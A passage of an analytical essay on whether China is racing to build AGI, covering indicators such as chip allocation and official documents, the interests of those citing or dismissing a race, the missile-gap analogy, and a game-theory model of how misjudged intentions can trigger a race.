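The change to watch for, according to the end of ChinaTalk's debate, is the government or major investors rapidly centralising resources while talking differently about AGI. Other observations would help too, particularly as chips become less scarce. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, according to Chan.

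| Observation | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| Ministries take chips from several companies and give them to one laboratory | Racing |
| Beijing admits H200s freely, but only for training the largest models | Racing |
| New Huawei chips go mostly to hospitals, factories and local cloud services | Spreading |
| Chips become plentiful and still nobody builds a giant cluster | Spreading |
| The state pays for a large cluster but rents most of it out to ordinary businesses | Hedging |

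The fourth observation would also help answer Luong's question about preference and necessity. While chips are scarce, a country that wants a giant cluster and one that doesn't may look the same.

A question about official texts needs wording that avoids the translation problem, such as "By 31 December 2027, will China's central government publish a document that funds a named project to build AI equal to people at most cognitive tasks?" A document that merely contained the words 通用人工智能 would not count. A secret project would not count either, so a "no" would be only modest evidence against racing.

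### Who gains from each answer

American companies and officials can cite a race with China to argue for things they want anyway. OpenAI has argued that copyright rules would hurt America's chances against China (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Ryan Hass, who hosts the Brookings podcast, said the Trump administration often used the race to explain its drive for more energy and less regulation of AI companies. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military.

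The commission looks for security risks in trade with China, and its reputation may limit what it can learn there. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that a delegation visited China in July 2026 and complained that it could not get many of the meetings it wanted. The analyst Denis Simon said that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, so Chinese executives had little to gain from speaking frankly.

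People who play down a race have interests too. The Chinese contacts of Graylin and colleagues most often asked Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, which would be easier if American officials thought China's aims were modest. China gave up nothing when Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang promised that it would not join "unrestrained international competition". An American chipmaker that wants to sell to China also gains if Washington worries less about a race. These motives are reasons to check each claim, but they don't make the claims false.

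### How a wrong forecast could come true

Lovely compares the AGI race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. In fact, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The false belief helped justify a large American build-up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the logic behind a race as a game. The numbers show what each outcome is worth to one country.

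| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

With these numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does, so evidence about China's aims would not change what Washington should do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view because they think racing greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe, even for the winner.

Suppose that risk cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing against a rival from 2 to 1. Racing is then better than holding back only if the chance that the rival is racing exceeds 50%. A country that raised its estimate from 40% to 60% because of a few ambiguous leaks would start to race. Its rival would see the new programme, make the same calculation and start one too.

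The first country's analysts might then say that they had been right all along. To guard against this, they should date their claims and make separate forecasts of what China will do if the United States starts a state AGI project and if it doesn't. An analyst might give China a 40% chance of starting its own project by the end of 2028 in the first case and 10% in the second. If the United States started a project in 2027 and China followed in 2028, that would be evidence about how China responds to an American race, but it would not show that China had been racing in 2024.
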